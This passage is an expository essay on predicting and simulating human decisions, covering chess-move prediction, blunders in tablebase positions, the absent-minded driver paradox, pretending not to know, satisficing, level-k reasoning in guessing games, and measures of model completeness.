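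Very highly rated accounts often belong to computers or cheats. Carlson removed the known ones, which had supplied at least three-quarters of the raw data at ratings of 3000 and above, leaving 105 people in the test at that level. Any remaining cheats would make engine scores look more useful than they are. But Carlson found a similar effect in the board game Go, including among professionals in 2014–15, before players could study with superhuman programs. Search scores helped to predict these professionals' moves but made almost no difference for amateurs.

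Matilda keeps a near-optimal player at full strength and uses its output as one piece of evidence about what a person will do. It learns from human games how much weight to give that evidence.

### How predictable can people be?

Even the best of these programs mispredicts roughly four moves in ten, but not all of those errors are faults in the program. The softmax agent, for example, chooses among three options with probabilities of 53%, 36% and 11%, so a simulator that knows these probabilities exactly will still guess correctly only 53% of the time.

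Monroe and colleagues suspect that programs are already close to this kind of limit for weak and intermediate players. Accuracy in predicting these players' moves seems to level off at around 50%, and making the model larger helps much less with them than with strong players. They think this is because weak play is simple but inconsistent, while strong play is more consistent but harder to understand, so a better model can learn more about strong players. Maia-3 made its largest gains with strong players, even without search.

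Some of what looks like chance is personal habit. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players using 20 games from each, which raised its accuracy in predicting their moves from 51.4% to 53.2%. Earlier methods had needed about 5,000 games per player for a similar gain, so a modeller with only a few games might have mistaken these habits for randomness. Carlson found that information about individual style helped more in predicting weaker players. It improved the logarithmic measure by 1.39% for players rated 1000–1250 and by 0.28% for those rated 2250–2500.

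These gains are fairly small, which fits the idea that a lot of the remaining variation is unpredictable. But they don't show the limit of prediction, because a program might still improve if given facts that nobody has recorded, such as how tired a player is. To measure a player's inconsistency directly, a researcher would have to present the same position many times without the player remembering earlier answers.

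### Measuring mistakes with perfect play

Perfect play can also help describe people by showing exactly when they go wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games. A database called a tablebase lists whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly.

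The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it made this result worse for the player, for example by turning a win into a draw. They used 24.6 million positions from an amateur website and 880,000 from top tournaments. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move could make those worse.

They wanted to know whether blunders depend more on the player's skill, the time left or the difficulty of the position. Their simple measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that were blunders. They then predicted whether a player had blundered, using equal numbers of blunders and other moves so that guessing would be right half the time. Difficulty alone gave 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left. More detailed measures of difficulty raised accuracy to 75%, and adding ratings and time did not improve it further.

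Skill does matter when everyone faces the same position. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers predicted blunders separately for each of 25 common positions, and the player's rating then gave 62% accuracy on average. Ratings predict blunders poorly in the full data because positions vary so much in difficulty. A player rated 1200 blunders less often in a position where 30% of the moves are blunders than a player rated 2700 does in one where 90% are.

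A simple formula roughly fits how often people blunder. Suppose a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder. If *b* of the *n* legal moves are blunders, then

chance of a blunder = *b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*)

The best value of *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If nine out of ten legal moves are blunders, the formula gives the amateurs a 37.5% chance (9/24) of blundering and the tournament players a chance of about 8%. If only one of the ten is a blunder, the chances are about 0.7% and 0.1%.

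This is the softmax rule with a payoff of 1 for every safe move and 0 for every blunder. The precision is the natural logarithm of *c*, about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players. Anderson and colleagues describe their formula as a kind of quantal response, though not quite a standard one, because it treats turning a win into a loss as no worse than turning it into a draw. In these positions, adding mistakes to perfect play describes reasonably well how often people blunder. But the tablebase provides only *n* and *b*, so the researchers had to estimate *c* from human games.

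The description also fails in particular positions. In the formula, a player with a higher *c* is always less likely to blunder, but Anderson and colleagues found several common positions in which stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The player already had a certain win and could only turn it into a draw, so these blunders were not gambles. The researchers don't know why the stronger players made them more often. The tablebase shows which moves give up the win, but it can't show that better players choose them more often.

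## How does forgetting separate real behaviour from optimal behaviour?

A person with a perfect memory can follow any plan. A prepared forgetter knows her memory is poor and picks a plan that works fairly well anyway, while an unprepared forgetter follows a plan that requires a better memory than she has. An optimal-agent simulator can represent the prepared forgetter if the modeller includes her poor memory among the agent's limits. Only a behaviour simulator will predict what the unprepared forgetter does, because she is making a mistake.

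In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it can lose information it once had. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes ordinary forgetfulness from absent-mindedness, in which an agent can't remember whether it has already made a decision. A person who forgets which floor she parked on is forgetful, but she is absent-minded if she can't remember whether she has taken today's pill.

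People have imperfect memories, but models of human behaviour usually assume perfect recall, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

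Suppose he decides to continue with probability *p* at any exit he reaches. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so

expected payoff = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3.

| Driver | What he does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | Continues, then exits | 4 |
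| Forgets, plans for it and can randomise | Continues with probability 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Forgets, plans for it but can't randomise | Always continues | 1 |
| Forgets and always thinks this is the first exit | Always continues | 1 |

Randomising helps because the driver has to do different things at the two exits to get home, and any fixed rule makes him do the same thing at both. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a lone decision maker who isn't absent-minded never needs to randomise.

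The last two drivers behave identically, although only one has planned well. They would act differently if the first exit were worth 3, the second 5 and the motel 1. The unprepared forgetter would still drive on to the motel and get 1, while a prepared forgetter who couldn't randomise would always exit and get 3.

Piccione and Rubinstein don't let the driver use reminders, but a real driver could stick a note on the dashboard after the first exit. With the original payoffs, a note that always worked would be worth up to 4 − 4/3, or about 2.67, to the prepared forgetter. The unprepared forgetter would see no value in the note, because he already expects to get home.

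### What should he do when he sees an exit?

All sides agree that the best plan to make in the bar is to continue with probability 2/3. They disagree about what the driver should think once he reaches an exit. He always knew he would reach one, and his preferences haven't changed, so it seems he should keep to his plan. But he can now ask which exit he is at.

If he follows the plan on many nights, he sees the first exit every night and the second on two nights in three. The first exit therefore makes up 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%, of the exits he sees. Suppose he accepts that figure and is free to choose a new *p* for the rest of the trip. His expected payoff is then

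0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*)

which is highest at *p* = 1/3, so he wants to abandon his plan. But a driver who continues less often is also less likely to be at the second exit, so his belief has to change as well. Piccione and Rubinstein show that belief and choice agree only when he continues with probability 4/9. That would earn him an average of only 1.19 per trip, less than he would get from the plan he made in the bar.

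Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. They argued that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His expected payoff is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 if he exits now, and 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 if he continues. Because the payoffs are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

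An agent who considers one choice at a time can also approve a bad plan. Suppose someone wins a prize only by pressing two buttons, and she plans to press neither. She gains nothing by changing her mind about just one of them. In their response to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein also asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his mind now says nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They said they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox, but they had already written that committing to the original plan is obviously the normative rule. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether good reasoning during the drive can conflict with that plan.

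A later Bayesian answer is to continue with probability 0.53. On this view, seeing an exit is news, because it rules out the possibility that the driver has already left the motorway. Trips that end at home or the motel pass two exits, and trips that end in the dangerous area pass only one, so he gives the longer trips twice the weight. His expected payoff becomes

2(4*p* − 3*p*²) / (1 + *p*)

which is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The bottom of the fraction is the average number of exits he sees per trip. He can therefore raise the result by leaving early and seeing fewer exits, even when this lowers what he earns per trip. With this answer he earns 1.28 on average, compared with 1.33 from the original plan.

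The double weighting is correct for some bets. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger whose route depends on chance. Half of all trips pass one junction and lose, a quarter pass two and lose, and a quarter pass two and win. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 on a winning trip, so buying one before setting out loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every junction gains $5 on average, because he always holds two tickets when he wins and often only one when he loses. The driver, by contrast, gets home only once per trip, no matter how many exits he passes.

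Tewolde and colleagues describe two ways of reasoning on the road that both support the best advance plan. The driver can give extra weight to trips with more exits and assume that he controls only his present choice. Or he can leave the probability of each trip unchanged and assume that he makes the same choice at the other exit. He gets the 0.53 answer if he combines the extra weight with the assumption that he makes the same choice at both exits.

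Readers of an online forum simulated millions of drives and found that continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit gave a higher average payoff than the other plans they tried. This confirms what the driver should decide in the bar, which nobody had disputed. The simulations don't settle what he should believe at an exit or how much he controls there, because the programmer chooses one rule for both exits before the trip starts.

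The driver's best plan takes only a line of algebra to find, but planning for a poor memory can be much harder. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that such planning amounts to finding the highest value of a polynomial, which may have many more variables than 4*p* − 3*p*². Tewolde and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems with no known fast method. A person may therefore know exactly how forgetful she is and still fail to find the best plan.

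### Making students forget

Testing the driver's problem on people requires a way to make them forget their own decisions within minutes. Huck and Müller, who ran an experiment in 2002, remarked that drugging the participants might work. They instead split the driving between two people, each of whom decided at one exit without knowing which one it was.

In *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006), players whose partners changed made each choice about as often as the random equilibrium predicts. When the same two people played together repeatedly, they settled into one always exiting and the other always staying on. With the driver's payoffs, this would earn an average of 2, because the person who stays on is equally likely to come first or second. A lone forgetful driver can't do this, because he can't assign himself different roles at exits that look the same.

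Deck and Sarangi made individual students forget by distracting them. They approached 54 undergraduates in busy places such as the student union and gave them handheld computers. In each five-second round, a student saw a small road map showing three payoffs and chose whether to exit or stay on. The student also had to match a letter for 10 cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive rounds. A student's first choice on a map applied to the first exit, and the second choice applied to the second exit.

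The distraction worked fairly well. In a later memory test, students correctly said whether they had seen a map for an average of 7.5 out of 14 maps, and guessing would have given 7. They did better on maps that didn't require memory. For example, over 40% of them stayed on the road every time on all three maps where the largest payoff was at the end, which would happen less than 2% of the time by guessing.

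The map closest to the original problem paid $1 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $2 at the end. About 65% of students took the first exit, 14% took the second and 22% stayed to the end. An unprepared forgetter who always thought they were at the first exit would have stayed on both times, which most students didn't do. A prepared forgetter would have a one-third chance of leaving at each exit they reached, and would earn $2.33 on average. The students earned about $1.76, less than the $2 they would have got by always staying on.

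They also chose "exit" equally often (about 65% of the time) both times they saw this map. We would expect this if they couldn't tell the two occasions apart.

At the end, with no time limit, the students programmed a car to do the same thing at both exits. On the $1, $5 and $2 map, 54% of them told the car to stay on even though they had taken the first exit themselves earlier. Deck and Sarangi see this as the conflict that Piccione and Rubinstein described.

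The evidence for that is suggestive at best. The students were distracted and short of time when they drove, but not when they programmed the car, so haste could explain some of the difference. On another map, which paid $2, $5 and $4, staying on was best both when planning in advance and by the reasoning that can lead a driver to exit. Yet 64% took the first exit, which Deck and Sarangi found puzzling. False memories may have contributed, since a driver who wrongly thinks she has already passed the first exit will take it by mistake. In the memory test, students claimed to recognise 57% of the maps when they had seen only 43%.

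### Forgetting that we forget

Outside the laboratory, people can often prepare for forgetting. In *Forgetting We Forget* (Ericson, 2011), students chose between a small automatic payment and a larger one that they would have to remember to claim about six months later. Their choices implied that they expected to claim the larger payment 76% of the time, but only 53% did.

Suppose one payment of $15 is automatic and another of $20 must be claimed. Someone who expects to remember 76% of the time values the larger payment at $15.20 and chooses it. At her true rate of 53%, it is worth only $10.60. A simulator of a prepared forgetter, who knows her true rate, would wrongly predict that she takes the $15. A behaviour simulator needs both the rate at which she expects to remember, to predict her choice, and the rate at which she actually does, to predict whether she claims the money.

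Forgetting can also spoil a strategy that works well for people with perfect memories. In repeated games where two players can either cooperate or cheat, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who use it and remember everything will always cooperate. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting Constrains the Emergence of Cooperative Decision Strategies*, asked participants to recall what members of a simulated group had done, and the participants made mistakes 10–24% of the time. In simulations, even smaller error rates greatly reduced the success of tit-for-tat.

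A short calculation shows why. If each player misremembers the other's last move with probability *e*, the chance that a player cooperates after *n* moves from memory is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.1, this falls to 55% after ten moves and eventually to 50%. Prepared forgetters could forgive a third of the cheating they remember, since some of it never happened. They would then cooperate about 86% of the time in the long run. But someone who always cheats would get cooperation 40% of the time instead of 10%.

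Some habits that seem irrational may be reasonable ways of coping with limited memory. Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, studied a game in which a poacher chooses sites to visit and a ranger tries to protect them. They modelled both players as automata, machines whose memory is a fixed number of internal states. Automata with enough memory learned to play the equilibrium. Those with less memory visited sites in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there and avoided places where something bad had happened. People playing the game online did the same.

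Liu and Halpern found that automata with limited memory performed better with habits such as choosing options in proportion to their chances of success. This habit looks like a mistake for a poacher choosing between unguarded sites. If a rhino is at one site 70% of the time and at another 30% of the time, a poacher who follows these proportions finds it 58% of the time, but one who always visits the first site finds it 70% of the time.

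In *More Than Irrational* (2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski try to infer how forgetful a person is from that person's behaviour. Their simulated users start in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T has the reward, so the user has to see the object and remember it on the way up. At each step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with a fixed probability.

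Zhu and colleagues trained users with different rates of forgetting to do as well as they could. A user with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the reward. One that forgot 40% of the time stayed to look at the object repeatedly, and one that forgot 70% of the time sometimes turned back to check. A user that immediately forgot everything guessed without looking. A program estimated such users' rates of forgetting from their behaviour, and its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. A second program learned to help them. It mostly left users with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones what to do.

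These results come only from simulated users, and the program was told in advance what kind of forgetting to look for. The simulated users had also learned to compensate for their poor memories. Someone like Ericson's students might instead look once, walk away confident and forget. The program could at first wrongly infer that this person has an excellent memory, because it treats few looks as a sign that a user doesn't need more.

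### Pretending not to know

Simulating someone who has forgotten something, or never knew it, can also be hard because the simulator knows it. The easiest solution is to keep that knowledge from the simulator, but that isn't always possible, especially when the simulator is a person. For example, a teacher who wants to know whether an explanation is clear has to imagine not understanding the subject.

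Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) named this problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. In their experiments, people who knew companies' actual earnings had to predict the forecasts of people who didn't. Their predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, although accuracy would have paid better. Trading in a market reduced this bias by about half. Research on hindsight has similarly found that people who know how an event turned out misjudge what they would have expected beforehand, even when researchers tell them to guard against this.

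In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) tested how well people can act as if they didn't know something. Half of the 1,001 adults they recruited played a version of Battleship, searching a grid of 25 squares for three hidden ships. The others played Hangman, guessing a hidden word letter by letter. Each person played five ordinary games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen and they earned a bonus for playing like someone who couldn't see it.

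The pretenders imitated ordinary play surprisingly well. In Battleship, after the researchers excluded 20 people who went straight to the ships, pretenders took 16.1 guesses on average, compared with 15.9 in ordinary games. In Hangman they made 2.8 wrong guesses instead of 1.9, but they made more of them on harder words, and their wrong guesses made sense given what they were pretending to know. They also reproduced some timing patterns, such as slowing down after a successful guess.

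One mistake players made when pretending was to overact. In ordinary games of Battleship, they made successful guesses about 0.11 seconds faster than unsuccessful ones. When they pretended, the gap was 0.29 seconds.

Pretend games also varied too little. The standard deviation of a person's misses per Battleship game averaged 2.6 in ordinary play but only 1.6 in pretend play. If misses roughly follow a bell curve, a player will have at least four more misses than their own average in about one ordinary game in 16, but someone predicting from pretend games would expect this in only about one in 150.

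Pretenders had particular trouble imagining which words would come to mind. Mazor and colleagues asked people to continue a half-finished game of Hangman in which the answer was a fruit and the letters so far were _A_A_A. Of those who didn't know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, presumably thinking of BANANA. Among pretenders, 78% of those who knew the answer was BANANA guessed B or N, compared with only 29% of those who knew it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group avoided P, as they should have, but didn't realise that they would have thought of BANANA without knowing the answer.

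Mazor and colleagues suggest that people pretend not to know something by using a simplified model of their own minds. We can observe ourselves weighing up options, but not how those options come to mind, so the model leaves that out. The pretenders may instead have ignored the answer on the screen. That would explain their successes, but not why they overacted or why their games were so alike.

The participants also watched recordings of other people's games and tried to identify the pretenders. They were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. A simple statistical program using three features of each game was right 72% of the time for Battleship and 60% for Hangman. A simulator of an uninformed player may therefore convince people who watch it and still differ measurably from real players.

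## What do people do when the best choice takes too much working out?

A player with a perfect memory may still lack the time or skill to work out the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which option serves them best. He wrote that recent research, especially on business firms, had raised great doubts about this picture. He later used the term "bounded rationality" for choice by agents with limited time, memory and computing power.

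### Settling for good enough

In 1956 Simon named a simpler way of choosing "satisficing." A satisficer sets an aspiration level, the least she will accept, then considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it.

Suppose she is selling a house, each offer is equally likely to be anything from $200,000 to $300,000, and waiting for each one costs her $2,000. Buyers she turns down don't come back. She takes the first offer of at least $260,000. Since 40% of offers are that high, she waits for 2.5 offers on average, which costs $5,000. The offer she accepts averages $280,000, so she ends up with $275,000 on average.

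An optimal seller turns down an offer if she expects to gain more than $2,000 by waiting for one more. In thousands of dollars, the expected gain over an offer of *r* is

(300 − *r*)² / 200

which equals 2 when *r* is 280. She therefore holds out for $280,000, and after costs she ends up with $280,000 on average. The satisficer loses less than 2% by comparison, and she didn't have to know the range of offers or do any algebra.

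She could have chosen a worse level, such as $295,000, and would then have waited for 20 offers on average and ended up with $257,500. Satisficers can protect themselves from a bad level by lowering it when nothing suitable turns up and raising it when good options are easy to find.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The best choice can be even harder to work out when it depends on how far other people have reasoned. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever picks the number closest to two-thirds of the average.

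Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 66.7, so there is no point in guessing higher. If everyone realises this, the average can't be more than 66.7 either, so there is no point in guessing above 44.4. Repeating the argument forever leaves only 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

People seldom follow a chain of imagined reactions to its end. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1935 that people do consider how others will react to them, but that the chain "breaks off comparatively soon" (quoted in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, 2025).

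The level-*k* model describes where it breaks off. A level-0 player guesses without thinking about the others, and such guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on, so that

guess at level *k* = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which gives 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and eventually 0.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. This avoids the slightly strange assumption that a level-2 player thinks everyone else is at exactly level 1. If players take 1.5 steps on average, the model's formula gives three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player then expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, so thinking one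 step further soon makes little difference in this model.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tried the game on 67 students in four groups, with a prize of 20 marks (about $13). Their guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33.3 (one step) or 22.2 (two steps), and at most a tenth reflected three or more. A guess of about 25 would have been best, so students who took two steps did well.

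The model assumes that players start from 50, but a student might have picked 33 for some unrelated reason. To test this, Nagel also ran the game with other multipliers. When the target was half the average, the guesses again clustered around one and two steps from 50, in this case 25 and 12.5. When the target was four-thirds of the average, the median guess was 66, close to the 66.7 predicted for one step from 50.

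Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. By the last round of the two-thirds game, the groups' averages had fallen to between 3 and 17. The guesses fell because each round started from a lower number, not because the students had learned to think further ahead. Two steps remained the most common choice when we count from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

### Why the equilibrium guess loses

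Students who have a few minutes to think and can win only a small prize may not try very hard. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared them with about 7,900 people who entered contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business paper *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. These readers had a week or two to think, and the prizes included two business-class tickets from London to New York or Chicago.

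| Players | Average guess | Two-thirds of the average | Winning guess in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Bonn | 36.7 | 24.5 | – |
| *Financial Times* | 18.9 | 12.6 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 25.5 | 17.0 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum* | 22.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

The readers guessed lower than the students, and about 13% of them chose the equilibrium. They all lost, because too many others had stopped at 33 or 22. (The equilibrium in *Expansión* was 1, the lowest number allowed.)

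People may stop early because they can't reason any further. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* calls this a common explanation, since full reasoning requires endless thoughts of the form "I think that you think that I think". But players may also stop because they expect others to. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 *Spektrum* readers who had explained the reasoning all the way to 0. Of these, 21 guessed between 0 and 1, and the other 29 guessed higher. The 50 guesses averaged 6, well below the winning 14.7, so most of those who allowed for other people's limits still didn't allow enough.

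Some readers ran an experiment instead of reasoning this way. One held the contest on the internet with 150 people, and the winning number was 14.81. He then entered 14.2 in *Spektrum* and nearly won. In effect, he built a small behaviour simulator and looked for the best response to it. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers said they ran their own trial, and half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants.

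The trial has to use the right people, though. When Nagel and colleagues compared results from 17 groups, the median guess was close to 0 in a game theory class and in one group made up mainly of game theorists. A guess of 14 would have been far too high in either group.

### Watching where people look

A guess shows where someone's reasoning ended but not how they got there. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) also recorded what people looked at while deciding.

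Two players bargained over about $5. The first proposed a division. If the second refused it, the sum fell to about $2.50 and the second made a proposal. If the first refused that, the sum fell to about $1.25 and the first made a final proposal. If the second refused that, both got nothing.

Backward induction solves this game by starting with the last round. In that round, the first player can keep nearly all of the $1.25 if the second player cares only about money. The second player therefore has to offer $1.25 in the second round and can keep the other $1.25. So in the first round, the first player needs to offer only $1.25.

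First players actually offered $2.11 on average. They might have wanted to be fair or feared a refusal, as in the ultimatum game. To separate these motives from limited reasoning, Johnson and colleagues had people bargain with a computer that the players knew would play optimally. Offers fell only to $1.84. After the researchers taught the players backward induction, their offers to the computer fell to $1.22.

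Replacing the person with a computer accounts for $0.27 of the total fall of $0.89, and the teaching accounts for $0.62, or about 70%. Johnson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gap to limited computation and some of it to fairness. The split is rough, because playing against the computer also removes any doubt about how well the other side reasons, and participants may have guessed from the lesson what the researchers wanted to see.

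A computer display tracked which sums players looked at, in what order and for how long. Someone using backward induction needs the last sum first, but the players' searches didn't follow the order or timing that the method requires and were consistent with looking only a little way ahead. A model of fair-minded people who calculate perfectly might explain generous offers to other people, but not this search pattern or the generous offers to a computer.

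When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers were about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. A trained player has good reason to offer more to someone who might refuse $1.25, so the higher offers don't necessarily mean the training failed.

People also fail at backward induction when much more is at stake. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in more than 40 years of data from the American game show *The Price Is Right*.

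### Treating thought as an expense

A player who stops thinking early may be right to do so, because thinking takes time and effort that have other uses. Researchers who study resource rationality ask how an agent can best use its limited ability to compute. They compare ways of reaching a decision, and the best one is

best procedure = argmax over *h* of [expected payoff from *h* − cost of *h*]

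where *h* is a procedure, such as "look two moves ahead and pick the best option".

Suppose a quiz contestant wins 10 coins for correctly naming the larger of two cities. Each fact she recalls independently has a 70% chance of pointing to the right city, and she picks the city that most of the facts point to. The last three columns show her expected payoff minus the cost of thinking, for three possible costs per fact.

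| Facts recalled | Chance of being right | Cost of 0.5 each | Cost of 0.3 each | Cost of 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | **6.50** | 6.70 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 78% | 6.34 | **6.94** | 7.24 |
| 5 | 84% | 5.87 | 6.87 | **7.37** |
| 7 | 87% | 5.24 | 6.64 | 7.34 |

If recalling each fact takes effort worth 0.3 coins to her, she should recall three and then answer, even though she will be wrong more than a fifth of the time. An optimal-agent simulator that includes this effort among her limits will make the same mistakes as her.

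Icard argues that this kind of approach narrows the gap between theories of what agents should do and theories of what they actually do, because what an agent should do depends on what it can do. Researchers can also use the approach to form hypotheses about real minds, and they have used it to study eye movements in reading, visual processing and the shortcuts people take in reasoning.

One difficulty is that choosing the best procedure also takes thought, and may be harder than the original problem. The contestant would need to know the 70% figure and work out the table before she could decide how many facts to recall. Defenders of the theory can answer that she doesn't have to do the calculation herself, because practice or evolution may have given her a habit that works well. But that makes the theory a claim about how her habits formed, and a habit formed in one setting may work badly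 in another.

### Can a cost of thinking explain anything?

The table also shows why these models arouse suspicion. The contestant is optimal at a cost of 0.5 if she recalls one fact, 0.3 if she recalls three, and 0.2 if she recalls five. The seller who settles for $260,000 would be optimal if each wait cost her $8,000 instead of $2,000. A modeller who picks the cost after seeing the behaviour can describe many kinds of mistake as good use of limited resources. This resembles the earlier problem that any behaviour is optimal for some goal.

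A modeller can answer the objection by estimating the cost once and then changing something else. If the contestant recalls five facts for a prize of 10 coins, each fact must cost her between about 0.19 and 0.26 coins. At the same cost, she should recall nine or eleven facts if the prize doubles. If she still recalls five, the model is wrong about her, unless the modeller lets the cost change too.

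Another reply is to measure the burden of thinking separately, for example by timing how long each fact takes to recall and finding out how much she would pay to save that time. This leaves less room to adjust the model afterwards, but thinking also takes effort, which is harder to measure. A modeller who adds an unmeasured penalty for effort to account for whatever the model still doesn't explain faces the same objection again.

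Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure how flexible a model is by fitting it to many artificial data sets that satisfy some basic constraints. They call the model restrictive if it fits most of them badly. A model that fits nearly all of them rules out very little, so it deserves little credit for fitting real people's behavior.

An older measure, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of possible data sets that a model can explain perfectly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) objects that two models can get the same score because each allows half of all possible patterns, even though only one of them captures a clear regularity.

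### How much of human choice do the models explain?

Since even a perfect simulator mispredicts some choices, a model's raw error rate doesn't show how good it is. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore compare a model with both random guessing and the best prediction possible from the same information:

completeness = (error from guessing − model's error) / (error from guessing − lowest possible error)

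A completeness of 0% means the model predicts no better than guessing, and 100% means no model could predict better without more information about the people or the situation.

They applied this to 23,137 choices from 486 games in which two players each pick one of three options. To estimate the lowest possible error, they predicted that people would choose whatever most others had chosen in the same game. They then tested the cognitive hierarchy model on three overlapping sets of games.

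| Type of game | Wrong by guessing | Wrong with cognitive hierarchy | Lowest possible | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option is always worse than another | 66% | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| Step-by-step reasoning misses a much better joint result | 66% | 44% | 34% | 68% |
| One option is clearly best against random play | 66% | 28% | 27% | 97% |

In the last type of game, a single step of reasoning gives a clear answer, and the model predicts almost as well as possible. It does worse on the second type, leaving about a third of the predictable behaviour unexplained, and the results don't show what it is missing. In one of those games, both players could get 80, but two level-1 players would get 60 each and two who reasoned further would get 40 each.

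Completeness varies widely in other areas. In prospect theory, people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. A version of this model was 92% complete at predicting the values that 179 students put on 50 lotteries. A model of how people produce sequences that are meant to look random was only 14% complete.

Fudenberg and colleagues recognise two possible explanations for the 92% in the earlier version of their article. Prospect theory may describe people well, or it may be flexible enough to fit almost anything. Ordinary completeness can't distinguish between these explanations, because it uses whichever settings of the model fit best.

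*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version that also counts how well a theory's other settings fit. A theory that allows many badly fitting settings gets a lower score, even if one of them fits perfectly. For example, a theory that allows the quiz contestant's cost to be anything from 0 to 2 coins would get less credit for her five facts than one that put the cost near 0.2 in advance.

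### Thousands of games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, ran a much larger test. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options, and recruited 4,900 people to play 20 games each. The players got no feedback between games, so their 93,460 choices show how people approach a game before they have learned from it.

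The researchers trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each option, and used its performance as the upper limit. A completeness of 100% therefore means predicting as well as the network, though better predictions may be possible.

Equilibrium was only 24% complete. A model of players who take one step of reasoning, dislike risk and make softmax errors reached 82% with the same settings for every game. Completeness rose to 97% when the researchers let other neural networks adjust the number of steps, the players' errors and their beliefs about other people's errors for each game. It was still 96% when the researchers fixed the number of steps at two and the networks adjusted only the errors and beliefs.

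Most of the improvement came from recognising that some games are harder than others. Differences in how well people responded to their own beliefs mattered more than differences in how they expected others to err. Games tended to be harder when they needed more steps of reasoning, involved awkward trade-offs, or had payoffs that were large, varied or unequal between the players.

A model that adjusts itself to every game can be criticized as too flexible, so the researchers tested it on data they hadn't used to fit it. They also combined the features that made games hard into an index of complexity, and checked it against things the model had not been designed to predict. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24).

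These correlations are weak, since complexity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in thinking time. They still support the idea that people make more mistakes in complex games because the answers are hard to work out, but they don't show that people stop thinking at the best moment. Showing that would require knowing what each player would have given up by thinking for another minute and how much it would have improved the choice.

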